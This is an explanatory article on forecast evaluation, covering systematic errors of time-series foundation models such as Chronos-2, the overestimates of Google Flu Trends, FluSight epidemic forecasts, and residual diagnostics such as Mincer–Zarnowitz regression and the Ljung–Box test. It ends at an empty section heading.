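Time-series foundation models forecast a new series from its history, called the context, without further training. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, an Amazon model with 120 million parameters. The model rescales the context using the context's own statistics, splits it into short stretches and processes them together. It accepts up to 8,192 past values and forecasts up to 1,024 steps at once. For each step it gives a set of quantiles, and the medians can serve as a single forecast curve.

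Developers usually compare these models by averaging their scores over thousands of series, which can hide a fault that recurs on one kind of series. A model with a MASE of 0.7 on 95% of the series and 2 on the rest averages 0.765, so it ranks above a model that scores 0.8 on every series. In the industrial tests by Haugland and colleagues, error relative to the seasonal naive forecast differed by 0.18 on average between data sources, but by only 0.05 between models on the same source.

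### Series with a known best forecast

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Salesforce's Moirai and Datadog's Toto for systematic errors using SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 kinds of generated series.

| Group | Kinds | Examples | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 4 | Straight line, exponential growth | Continue the trend |
| Repeating patterns | 6 | Sine wave, sawtooth | Repeat the pattern |
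| Changing waves | 3 | Damped sine wave, chirp (a wave of changing frequency) | Continue the change |
| Independent noise | 9 | Normal, Poisson | Mean or median |
| Random series with memory | 6 | Random walk | Depends on the process; the last value for a random walk |

Each kind has 1,024 series of 256 steps. The models received the first 208 steps and forecast the last 48.

Two of the measures divide the model's MAE by that of a simple baseline, either repeating the last value or always forecasting the historical mean. Two others describe the shape of the forecast. If c is the mean of the context, then

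mean bias ratio = share of steps at which yₜ − c and yₜ − ŷₜ have the same sign

path volatility ratio = average ∣yₜ − yₜ₋₁∣ / average ∣ŷₜ − ŷₜ₋₁∣.

The mean bias ratio is the share of forecasts that err towards the series' historical mean, which means they are too low when the series is above it or too high when the series is below it. A value of 0.5 means that errors towards and away from the mean are equally common. A path volatility ratio above 1 means that the forecast moves less from step to step than the series does.

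These two ratios detect damping but not the other faults in the sine-wave example. The forecast with swings 20% too small has a mean bias ratio of 1 and a path volatility ratio of 1.25. The forecast that is 2 units too high and the one that is an hour late both have ratios of about 0.5 and 1, the ideal values.

### The pull towards the mean

On trends and periodic series, all three models tended to miss towards the historical mean, and their forecasts moved too little.

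| | Chronos-2 | Toto | Moirai | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias ratio | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Path volatility ratio | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 1 |

These are averages too, and Chronos-2's results vary widely between kinds of series:

| Series | Mean bias ratio | Path volatility ratio | Error relative to forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Damped sine wave | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
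| Exponential growth | 0.92 | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| Chirp | 0.87 | 2.83 | 1.06 |

Chronos-2 continued the sawtooth almost perfectly but badly damped the exponential and the chirp. On the chirp, always forecasting the historical mean would have been slightly more accurate. On straight lines, almost every forecast fell short of the line, giving a mean bias ratio of 0.98, but the error was only 1% of the baseline's. The mean bias ratio gives only the direction of the errors, so a high value matters only if the errors are also large.

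The training loss probably explains part of the pull. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) gave three models a series that moved between 0 and 1. When it moved in a regular cycle, all three forecast it similarly. When it moved at random, TimesFM, which Google trained on squared error, forecast values near the mean. The forecasts of Chronos-Bolt, which was trained on quantiles, moved towards the median. The original Chronos, which forecasts by choosing among discrete values, tended to predict either 0 or 1.

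Chronos-2 also learns quantiles, so its median should be cautious whenever the future is uncertain. A model trained on real series may have learned that steep growth often levels off. If so, a forecast below an exponential curve could be the correct median across all series that start the same way. The same kind of damping minimises squared error in river forecasts. The low forecast is still an error for a user who knows from the formula that the growth will continue.

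### When a flat forecast is right

Nobody can predict the exact path of the 15 kinds of random series, and a flat forecast is often the best one available. Chronos-2 did about as well as possible on two of them, with an error 1.00 times that of the historical mean on normal noise and 1.02 times that of persistence on random walks.

The shape measures would be misleading here. Always forecasting the mean of pure noise gives a mean bias ratio of 1, and a level forecast of a random walk has an infinite path volatility ratio. Even a little noise raises the path volatility ratio. If the daily cycle between 90 and 110 had random noise with a standard deviation of 2, a perfect forecast of the cycle would have a ratio of about 1.6. A median forecast should therefore match the volatility of a series only if the series is almost fully predictable. Ghoroghchian and colleagues report the shape measures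 only for trends and periodic series, which avoids most of this problem.

In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 200 steps of series in which each value is β times the previous one plus noise, and asked them to forecast the next 200. Both models returned nearly flat lines, and the paper advises against using either on such series. But the best forecast h steps ahead is βʰ times the last value. With β = 0.6, only 0.6% of the last value remains after ten steps, so the rest of the forecast should be almost flat.

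The test on series that alternate between steady rises and steady falls gives better evidence of a fault. TimesFM-2.5 lost the pattern once each rise or fall reached 25 steps, even though the context still contained four full cycles. Chronos-2 lost it at 50 steps, when it had only two cycles to learn from.

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) found a clearer case of a harmful pull. They generated series that grew along an S-shaped curve and had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began. By the 48th step, the average forecast had fallen to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. The models' MASE over the 48 steps ranged from 5.30 to 12.22, compared with 1.11 for persistence.

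TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, was much more reliable over short horizons. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, its average error over 12 steps was at most 1.31 times that of the best method tested. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 and 2.75 for Chronos-2.

Forecasting the median can also cause bias in the narrow sense. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated demand for a product that sells nothing in about 70% of periods. The median is then zero or close to it, and always forecasting zero had the lowest MASE of any method. TimesFM-3's median forecast came close to that score, but it was so low on average that a shop using it would keep running out of stock. Averaging the model's nine quantiles instead removed nearly all the bias. *When, Not How Much* (2026) reports a similar difference on data with rare events. Excluding one dataset, median forecasts were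 nearly flat in 14.4% to 65.3% of test windows, while forecasts from models that return a mean or another point output were nearly flat in at most 3.9%.

### Further training on the simple series

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then trained Chronos-2 further on their generated series to see whether this would correct its errors. After training on exponential curves alone, its percentage error and path volatility ratio improved by more than 50%. Rescaling its inputs therefore does not prevent the model from forecasting exponential growth.

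Training on all 28 kinds at once reduced the error relative to the baselines by a median of only 1.4%. The researchers suggest that the architecture cannot learn so many simple patterns together. That is possible, but they tried only one training setup and acknowledge that a longer run or other settings might help.

### An upstream gauge and a leaked stock price

SimpleTimeBench also tests whether a model can use a leading indicator, a second series that helps predict the target. Here the indicator is an exact copy of the target, 48 steps ahead of it, so its past values include the values to be forecast. Chronos-2 hardly used it. On random walks, adding the indicator reduced the model's error relative to persistence from 1.02 to 0.98, while copying the indicator would have reduced it to zero. Further training on indicators for random series lowered the relative error to 0.77, so the model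 can learn to use them at least partly.

Moirai and Toto did worse when given a second series, even an unrelated one. Moirai's error on random walks rose from 1.07 to 4.75 times that of a persistence forecast, and Toto's rose to a similar level. On series that jump between constant levels, both models scored 2.07. Such close agreement between different models may mean that the test handled the second series incorrectly.

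Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear on real hourly flow data from the Delaware River in 2024. DLinear is a linear model with 840 parameters, which they fitted to earlier data from the same river. Changes in flow take roughly 14 hours to travel from a gauge at Montague, New Jersey, to one at Trenton, about 100 miles downstream. The researchers forecast the flow at Trenton for the next 14 hours, with and without the Montague readings.

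They also forecast NVIDIA's share price 16 days ahead and gave the models an indicator that contained the price 16 days later. No investor could have this indicator, but it tests whether a model can copy an answer included in its input.

| Test and model | MASE without indicator | MASE with indicator | MSE without indicator | MSE with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 12.8 million | 6.05 million |
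| Delaware, Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 8.99 million | 8.05 million |
| NVIDIA, DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 71.8 | 11.5 |
| NVIDIA, Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

The high MASE values do not mean that the models were worse than persistence, because the denominator is the error of a one-step forecast.

Adding the upstream gauge improved DLinear's river forecasts much more than Chronos-2's, but DLinear's were worse without it. With the gauge, the two models' MASEs differed by less than 1%, and Chronos-2 had a slightly lower percentage error (5.88% against 6.07%). However, DLinear's MSE was 25% lower, which suggests that Chronos-2 made more large errors. In the stock test, DLinear did much better on every measure.

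Ghoroghchian and colleagues note that the forecasts from Chronos-2 and DLinear look similar in plots of the full series. The difference appears only in close-ups of the 100 hours on either side of the river's highest peak and the 30 days on either side of a peak in the share price. There, Chronos-2's forecast is "muted and delayed" even with the indicator, while DLinear's follows the rise almost exactly.

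### Shorter leads and newer models

These models do not always ignore leading indicators. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested shorter leads in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, using random noise as the indicator. The target was 0.8 times the indicator's value 8 or 16 steps earlier, plus new noise.

| Forecast | MAE, 8-step lead | MAE, 16-step lead |
|---|---|---|
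| Chronos-2 without the indicator | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| Chronos-2 with the indicator's past values | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| Sparse linear regression fitted to the same context | 0.493 | 0.491 |

Chronos-2 clearly used the indicator, though less well at the longer lead. In another experiment, a spike or dip in one series caused a delayed response in the target. Chronos-2's forecasts of the response became weak at long delays, but a simple regression still recovered much of it. The 48-step lead in SimpleTimeBench may therefore be especially hard for Chronos-2, possibly because the layers that combine different series link only values from the same stretch of time, so a delayed signal must also pass through other layers.

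Newer models were not better at this task. Adding the indicator barely improved the forecasts of TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, even when the target was an exact delayed copy of it. At the 8-step lead, TimesFM-3's MAE fell from 0.80 to 0.70 when it also received the indicator's future values, although these contained no further information about the target. Accuracy can therefore depend on how a forecaster supplies a series as well as on what the series contains.

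Ansari and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2, report much larger benefits from related series in other settings. They trained the model partly on generated series with delayed relationships. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, letting it combine related series raised its average skill over the seasonal naive forecast by 4.1 percentage points. In simulations of river flow at 1,582 German catchments, weather data raised Chronos-2's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency from 0.15 to 0.68. An LSTM ensemble trained on those catchments reached 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it after further training. Rain usually affects a river within days, so weather data is easier to use than a copy of the target from 48 steps earlier.

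### From generated series to real ones

Ebrahim and colleagues tested how well results on generated series predict results on real ones. For each of 1,000 real monthly series, they found the ten most similar generated series and used the results on those to predict how TimesFM-3's error would compare with that of an automatically chosen ARIMA model. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual relative errors was only 0.06. Real series mix trends, seasonal patterns and irregular movements in proportions that the generated series did not reproduce.

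## Google Flu Trends and its repeated overestimates

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. In its first published test, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. A few years later, the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. A high correlation does not rule out this kind of bias.

### From search queries to doctor visits

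The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from clinics on how many patients have a fever with a cough or sore throat. In 2008, the CDC needed one to two weeks to publish each figure. Google designed Flu Trends to estimate the current week's figure with a delay of about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They counted how often people in each state typed each of 50 million common queries, week by week from 2003 to 2008, and divided by the total number of searches there. Their model links the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, I(t), to the share of searches related to it, Q(t):

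logit(I(t)) = α × logit(Q(t)) + error,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a coefficient estimated from past data.

They chose the queries by fitting this model to each one separately in nine US regions, leaving out a quarter of the weeks at a time. This gave 36 correlations per query, and they ranked the queries by an average of these. They then added up the top-ranked queries, and the sum of the best 45 matched the held-out weeks most closely. All 45 had some connection with flu, but 19 of the next 55 did not, including some about high school basketball, which people also search for in winter.

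The final model had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC data it was fitted to, which ended in March 2007. Over 42 later weeks, the mean was 0.97 and the lowest correlation in any region was 0.92. In a plot for New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, the model's estimates and the CDC data rise and fall together. The paper does not report a mean residual, an RMSE or a comparison with a simple baseline.

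### 100 weeks out of 108

Flu Trends' first failure was an underestimate. In 2009, it missed the first US wave of the H1N1 pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google rebuilt the model that September using data from the start of the pandemic. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) judged both versions by correlation and by RMSE, which rises when estimates are biased.

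*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rebuilt Flu Trends model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in 2012–13 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. It also placed the 2012–13 peak three weeks late.

These errors were predictable. A large error one week tended to precede a large error the next, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with two models that used older CDC data:

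| Estimate | MAE |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Lagged CDC data with seasonal terms | 0.311 |
| Flu Trends, its past errors, lagged CDC data and seasonal terms | 0.232 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The second model also allows for the time of year, so it is not pure persistence, but Lazer and colleagues report that even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate than Flu Trends. They also cite a 2010 study in which Flu Trends was not much better than a simple projection from two-week-old CDC data. The searches still contained useful information, since adding Flu Trends to the lagged data lowered the error by a quarter.

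Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates. Heavy press coverage may have had this effect in 2012–13, but Lazer and colleagues argue that it can't explain two years of overestimates. They suspect changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely followed Flu Trends' errors. The evidence is indirect because Google never published the 45 queries Flu Trends used.

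### Why correlation misses a wrong scale

Suppose new search suggestions double Q, the share of searches related to flu, while the amount of illness stays the same. For small shares, the logit is close to a logarithm, so doubling Q adds about ln 2 to each week's logit(Q). This multiplies every estimate by about 2 to the power α, so the estimates roughly double if α is 1.

The correlation stays the same because it uses standardised values. To calculate it, one subtracts the mean from each series and divides by the standard deviation. If every estimate ŷ becomes a + bŷ, with b positive, the mean becomes a + bm and the standard deviation becomes b s_f. The standardised estimate is then

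(a + bŷ − a − bm) / (b s_f) = (ŷ − m) / s_f,

which is what it was before. The offset a and the scale b have both cancelled out.

An overlay plot is a better check here because a curve that peaks at twice the right height is easy to see. It is less useful for small errors outside the flu season. The vertical axis of the 2009 plot runs from 0 to 12%, so an overestimate of half a percentage point covers only about 4% of it.

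### Mean residuals and signs

The following invented season has a correlation of 0.98 between the estimates and the actual values, which are percentages of doctor visits.

| Week | Estimate | Actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.8 | −3.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.2 | −3.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

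The mean residual is −2, so the estimates are 2 points too high on average. To judge whether a mean residual could be chance, a forecaster needs an interval around it. The usual formula assumes independent residuals, but neighbouring weeks tend to have similar errors and so provide less information. If ρ is the autocorrelation of the residuals at a lag of one week, n weeks are worth roughly

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

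independent ones. For example, 108 weekly residuals might have a mean of −0.6, a standard deviation of 0.8 and an autocorrelation of 0.8. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.75 to −0.45. With the correction they are worth only 12 independent weeks, and the interval widens to about −1.06 to −0.14. The bias is still distinguishable from zero, but its size is much less certain. The correction also assumes that the autocorrelation fades steadily at longer lags. Errors that return every winter break that assumption, so the true interval could be wider still.

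A simpler check is to count the overestimates. Flu Trends overestimated in 100 of 108 weeks. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and independent, there would be about 54 overestimates, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so 100 is almost nine standard deviations above the expected number. Even if the 108 weeks provided only as much information as 12 independent weeks, the chance of at least 11 of those 12 errors being in the same direction would be about 0.6%.

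Counting how many estimates are too high and how many are too low ignores the size of the errors, so the count can lead to a different conclusion about bias than the mean residual does. If seven estimates are 1 point too high and one is 7 points too low, the mean residual is zero, even though seven of the eight errors have the same sign.

### Regressing actual on predicted values

The mean residual in the invented season doesn't show that the errors grow with the estimate, from 0.5 points at an estimate of 2% to more than 3 points at 8%. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, a check from economics, does. It fits a line that predicts the actual value from the forecast:

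yₜ = a + b ŷₜ + uₜ,

where u is what the line leaves unexplained. If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1.

In the example, the estimates average 5 and the actual values average 3. The slope is

b = Σ (ŷₜ − 5)(yₜ − 3) / Σ (ŷₜ − 5)² = 18/36 = 0.5,

and the intercept is 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. An estimate of 8% therefore corresponds to an actual value of about 4.5%. Replacing each estimate with 0.5 + 0.5ŷ lowers the MAE from 2 to 0.175 points and leaves the correlation at 0.98. The improvement would probably be smaller in a new season, because the line was fitted to these eight weeks.

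Forecasters normally test the intercept and slope together, again allowing for autocorrelation. The regression is good at detecting some faults but not others, as the three sine-wave forecasts show:

| | 2 units too high | Swings 20% too small | One hour late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2 | −25 | 3.4 |
| Slope | 1 | 1.25 | 0.97 |

The late forecast almost passes this test, and a damped forecast can pass it completely. The slope equals r × s_y / s_f, where r is the correlation between the forecast and actual values, s_y is the standard deviation of the actual values, and s_f is that of the forecast. The slope is exactly 1 when s_f is r times s_y, which also gives the lowest squared error for that correlation. A river forecast can therefore pass and still be too low at most flood peaks.

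### Revisions and recalibration

Google revised the model again in August 2013 and August 2014, then stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged it against goals it was never designed to meet. Its developers had presented it as a supplement to official data, and some forecasters used it that way. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes using Flu Trends in a forecasting competition to fill in recent weeks for which CDC data were missing or still subject to revision.

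Kandula and Shaman also object that earlier studies, including the one by Lazer and colleagues, used CDC data in their final form. The first figure for each week comes from incomplete reports, and the CDC may revise it for weeks afterwards. A baseline built on final data therefore uses information that nobody had at the time.

To make a fairer comparison, they used archived first releases. They also corrected Flu Trends with a model that combined its current estimate with official data and Flu Trends estimates from the previous three weeks. The table shows the MSE against the final CDC figures for the country and its ten health regions. The first three columns use only information available at the end of each week, while the CDC's first figure for that week appeared six days later.

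| Season | Forecast from official data | Flu Trends | Corrected Flu Trends | CDC's first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 | 0.158 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 | 0.175 |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 | 0.083 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.119 |

Without correction, Flu Trends did worse than the forecast from official data in four of the five seasons, so the original criticism still holds under the fairer test. With correction, it did better than that forecast in every season except 2012–13, when the correction still removed 89% of its squared error.

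Kandula and Shaman also say that corrected Flu Trends was more accurate than the CDC's first figure, but their results don't seem to support this. The CDC's first figure had a lower error than corrected Flu Trends in four of the five seasons. The error they used for the comparison matches that of their one-week-ahead forecast from official data. The corrected estimate's advantage was that it came almost a week earlier.

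### Epidemic forecasts around the peak

US flu forecasters now predict hospital admissions, and the CDC compares their forecasts with a persistence baseline. Its FluSight project collects weekly forecasts from about 30 teams for up to three weeks ahead and takes their median as an ensemble forecast. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only 6 of 23 individual models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second.

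*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ensemble has done better. The table gives the MAE of the ensemble's national forecasts, in weekly admissions.

| Season | Persistence | FluSight ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 4,649 | 3,931 |
| 2023–24 | 3,369 | 2,890 |
| 2024–25 | 6,698 | 4,103 |

These averages hide errors at the turning points. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble's 50% prediction intervals missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. The models' 95% intervals contained the fewest outcomes in the week admissions peaked.

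The 2024–25 season was harder to forecast. Weekly admissions had two peaks and exceeded 50,000, compared with less than 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) evaluates a model that the two researchers ran live that season. The model learns the pattern of change in recent weeks and continues it. The paper compares it with persistence and with a model from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. The errors it reports cover a different set of forecasts from those in the previous table.

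| Forecast | National MAE | State MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 9,227 | 206 |
| Delphi's model | 7,885 | 155 |
| Redman and Mullany's model | 12,434 | 271 |
| Same model, capped at the highest value of the previous two seasons | 7,384 | 173 |

Redman and Mullany's model did better than both other models in the first five weeks and better than persistence after the peak. But its forecasts were far too high from early January to late February, which made it worse than persistence over the whole season. Continuing a trend is especially risky when forecasting several weeks ahead. If admissions go from 20,000 to 40,000 in a week, continued doubling gives a forecast of 160,000 for two weeks later. If admissions instead reach 50,000 and then fall back to 40,000, the persistence forecast of 40,000 is correct.

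The cap fixed most of this, but Redman and Mullany added it after the season ended. It also makes forecasts too low whenever a season is more severe than the previous two, as this one was.

Delphi's flu model made the opposite error, predicting the downturn far too early. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, note that they had only two usable seasons of hospital data to train on, both of which had peaked earlier. Most of the flu models Delphi reviewed had errors about twice as large near the peak as before or after it. Delphi's COVID-19 forecasts did not turn down too early, and the best ones were, if anything, too quick to predict a rise.

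The mean residual for a whole season can hide such errors. A persistence forecast is too low while admissions rise and too high while they fall, so its one-week residuals sum to zero if the season ends at the level where it started. Calculating the mean residual separately for each phase reveals the pattern. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low, while those made within a week of the peak tended to be too high.

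Even an ideal forecast would show some of that pattern, for the same reason that ideal weather forecasts miss records. Nobody knows which week is the peak until later, so grouping forecasts by their distance from the peak selects them by outcome. It is fairer to group them by what forecasters knew at the time, such as all weeks that followed three consecutive rises. This selection effect can't explain why Redman and Mullany's model was less accurate than persistence over the whole season, because that comparison included every week.

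## Residual plots compared with residual tests

The mean residual and the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression each test for a fault specified in advance. A residual plot can reveal faults nobody thought to test for, but people also see patterns in pure noise. Statisticians have compared plots with tests directly, but on ordinary regression models rather than forecasts. Forecasters need further checks because the order of the residuals matters and because a forecast can be useless even if its residuals show no pattern.

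### Hiding the real plot among 19 others

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) used the lineup protocol. The researcher hides the real residual plot among 19 plots of simulated residuals, and an observer who hasn't seen the real one picks the plot that looks most different. If the model is correct, the real plot is one of 20 similar ones, so the observer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, which matches the 5% false-alarm rate of most statistical tests.

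The researchers simulated the residuals of a correct model by drawing random numbers from a normal distribution, regressing them on the same predictors and rescaling the resulting residuals to match the real ones. Each plot showed residuals against fitted values, which are the model's predictions. Observers therefore looked at a cloud of points around a level line rather than judging the gap between two curves, as they would in an overlay plot.

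The data were artificial, so the researchers knew what was wrong with each model. Some regressions left out a curved term, which bends the residuals into a U, an S, an M or three Us side by side. Others had uneven noise, which spreads the residuals into a triangle or a butterfly shape. They recruited 443 people online, who made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups with 50 to 300 points per plot.

The table shows how often people and the standard test for each fault rejected the model, when the fitted values were evenly spread.

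| Fault | Standard test | People |
|---|---|---|
| Missing curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven noise | 76% | 56% |

The standard test for curvature missing from the model was RESET, which checks whether adding powers of the fitted values improves the regression. The standard test for uneven noise was the Breusch–Pagan test, which checks whether the squared residuals depend on the predictors. People found only one fault that the standard test missed, a butterfly-shaped pattern in a plot of 50 points, where the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

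Li and colleagues conclude that the standard tests are too sensitive and that many of the departures the tests flag are too small to affect later results. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It measured which faults people notice but not how much those faults affect later results, and every model in the table was in fact wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out how large a departure is too large.

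People had one clear advantage in that they didn't need to know what to look for. RESET requires the user to choose the highest power to test, and with the usual choice of four, it often missed the three Us. The tests' ability to find a fault also varied much more with the spread of the fitted values than people's did.

A plot of residuals against fitted values doesn't show their order in time. A forecaster could instead plot the residuals over time and hide that plot among 19 others that show the same residuals in shuffled order. For one-step forecasts with independent residuals, nobody should be able to pick out the real plot.

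### Automated plot reading

Having people read every residual plot is slow and expensive. In *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to do this on simulated regressions with known faults. The network uses a picture of the plot and a few summary statistics to estimate how far the residuals are from those of a correct model. In simulations, it was less sensitive than the standard tests but more sensitive than people, and slightly weaker at detecting curvature that the regression had left out.

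The paper also shows how a correct model can produce a suspicious plot. If most of the data lie at one end of the range, the residuals there spread more widely only because there are more of them, and the cloud looks like a triangle. The Breusch–Pagan test wrongly rejected one such model, with a p-value of 0.046.

*Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns the network's estimate into a test. The software scores the real plot and 100 simulated ones, and the p-value is roughly the share of simulated plots that score at least as high as the real one. In one example, the points in the residual plot spell out a sentence. The software flags this plot, and tests for uneven or non-normal noise would too, but RESET would not.

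The software is built for regression, not forecasting. It checks how stable a result is by refitting the model to randomly drawn data points, which destroys their order in time. Users can replace most of its parts, but a version for forecasts would need simulated plots that preserve time order and probably a newly trained network.

### Autocorrelation plots and the Ljung–Box test

Forecasters usually look for leftover patterns in time with an autocorrelation plot, which shows the correlation between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If n residuals are independent, each of these autocorrelations is approximately normal with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n, as LibreTexts' *Assessing the Residuals* explains. About 95% of them should therefore fall within

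±1.96/√n,

which the plot shows as two horizontal lines. The limits are ±0.196 for 100 residuals and ±0.063 for the 966 test days of the S&P 500. They also assume that the variance stays the same. Volatile days cluster in stock markets, so the limits are too narrow there.

In a plot with 20 lags, there is a 64% chance that at least one autocorrelation of independent residuals falls outside the limits. The Ljung–Box test avoids this problem by combining the first L autocorrelations into one number:

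Q* = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over k = 1 to L.

If the residuals are white noise, meaning uncorrelated with a constant mean and variance, Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with L − K degrees of freedom, where K is the number of model parameters. The textbook section *Residual diagnostics* suggests 10 lags, or two full seasons if the series is seasonal, but no more than n/5.

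Suppose that a forecast with no fitted parameters leaves 100 residuals, with autocorrelations of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 at the first three lags. All three are inside the limits of ±0.196, so the plot gives no warning. The test gives

Q* = 100 × 102 × (0.18²/99 + 0.17²/98 + 0.16²/97) = 9.04.

With three degrees of freedom, white noise exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects it (p = 0.03).

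The autocorrelation test can't detect a constant offset, because its formula first subtracts the mean residual. Suppose the daily sine wave also contains unpredictable noise, while the three wrong forecasts remain smooth curves. The forecast that is 2 units too high leaves only noise around −2, so it should pass. The damped forecast and the late forecast both leave a daily wave in the residuals, so they fail, given enough data. But their autocorrelation plots have the same shape, with a trough at 12 hours and a peak at 24, so neither the plot nor the test distinguishes the two faults.

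### What an autocorrelation is worth

With regression residuals it was hard to say whether a small departure mattered, but for one-step forecasts there is a simple way to estimate it. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of r₁, the best linear guess at the next residual, based on the last one, is r₁ times the last one (after removing any bias). Adding this guess to the forecast multiplies the MSE by

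1 − r₁².

For the 100 residuals above, r₁ is 0.18, so the correction lowers the RMSE by 1.6%. One-hour-ahead persistence forecasts of the magnetic storm index have a residual autocorrelation of 0.31, so the same correction would lower their RMSE by about 5%.

A long record can make a negligible autocorrelation highly statistically significant. Sixteen years of hourly data contain about 140,000 residuals. An autocorrelation of 0.02 at a lag of one hour would give a Q* of about 56, well above the 5% limit of 3.84 for one lag. Correcting for this autocorrelation would lower the RMSE by 0.02%.

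In *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, Hyndman (2014) expects residuals to fail the test when there is enough data, because no model is perfect. The question is then whether anyone can find a better model, and sometimes nobody can. According to OTexts, forecasts with autocorrelated errors can still be unbiased, but their prediction intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

### Why ideal multi-step forecasts fail the test

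Even the best possible forecast leaves autocorrelated residuals if it looks more than one step ahead. On a random walk, the residual of a five-day persistence forecast is the sum of the last five daily changes. The next day's residual contains four of the same changes, so the two have a correlation of 0.8. For a horizon of h steps, the autocorrelation at lag k is

(h − k)/h for k < h, and zero from lag h onwards.

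With h = 5, the autocorrelations are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at the first four lags and zero after that. If 100 residuals had exactly these values, Q* over ten lags would be about 124. The 5% limit is 18.3, so the test would reject the forecast even though nobody can improve it.

The forecaster can't use this autocorrelation because the relevant errors aren't known in time. On Monday, a trader forecasting the price five trading days later knows how the forecast for Monday turned out, but not how the forecasts for the four days in between will. The latest known error is therefore five trading days older than the new forecast's error. In other series too, the errors of an ideal h-step forecast can be correlated up to lag h − 1 but not beyond.

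A forecaster should therefore run the check separately for each horizon and look only at lags of h or more. The limits need widening too, because autocorrelation at short lags makes the estimates at longer lags less precise. By a standard approximation known as Bartlett's formula, their variance is

(1 + 2 Σ ρₖ²)/n, summed over k = 1 to h − 1,

where ρₖ is the true autocorrelation at lag k. For 100 five-day forecasts of a random walk, this widens the limits from ±0.20 to ±0.36. Another option is to keep only every fifth forecast, which makes the ordinary test valid again but leaves just 20 residuals.

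### A network trained to predict another network's errors

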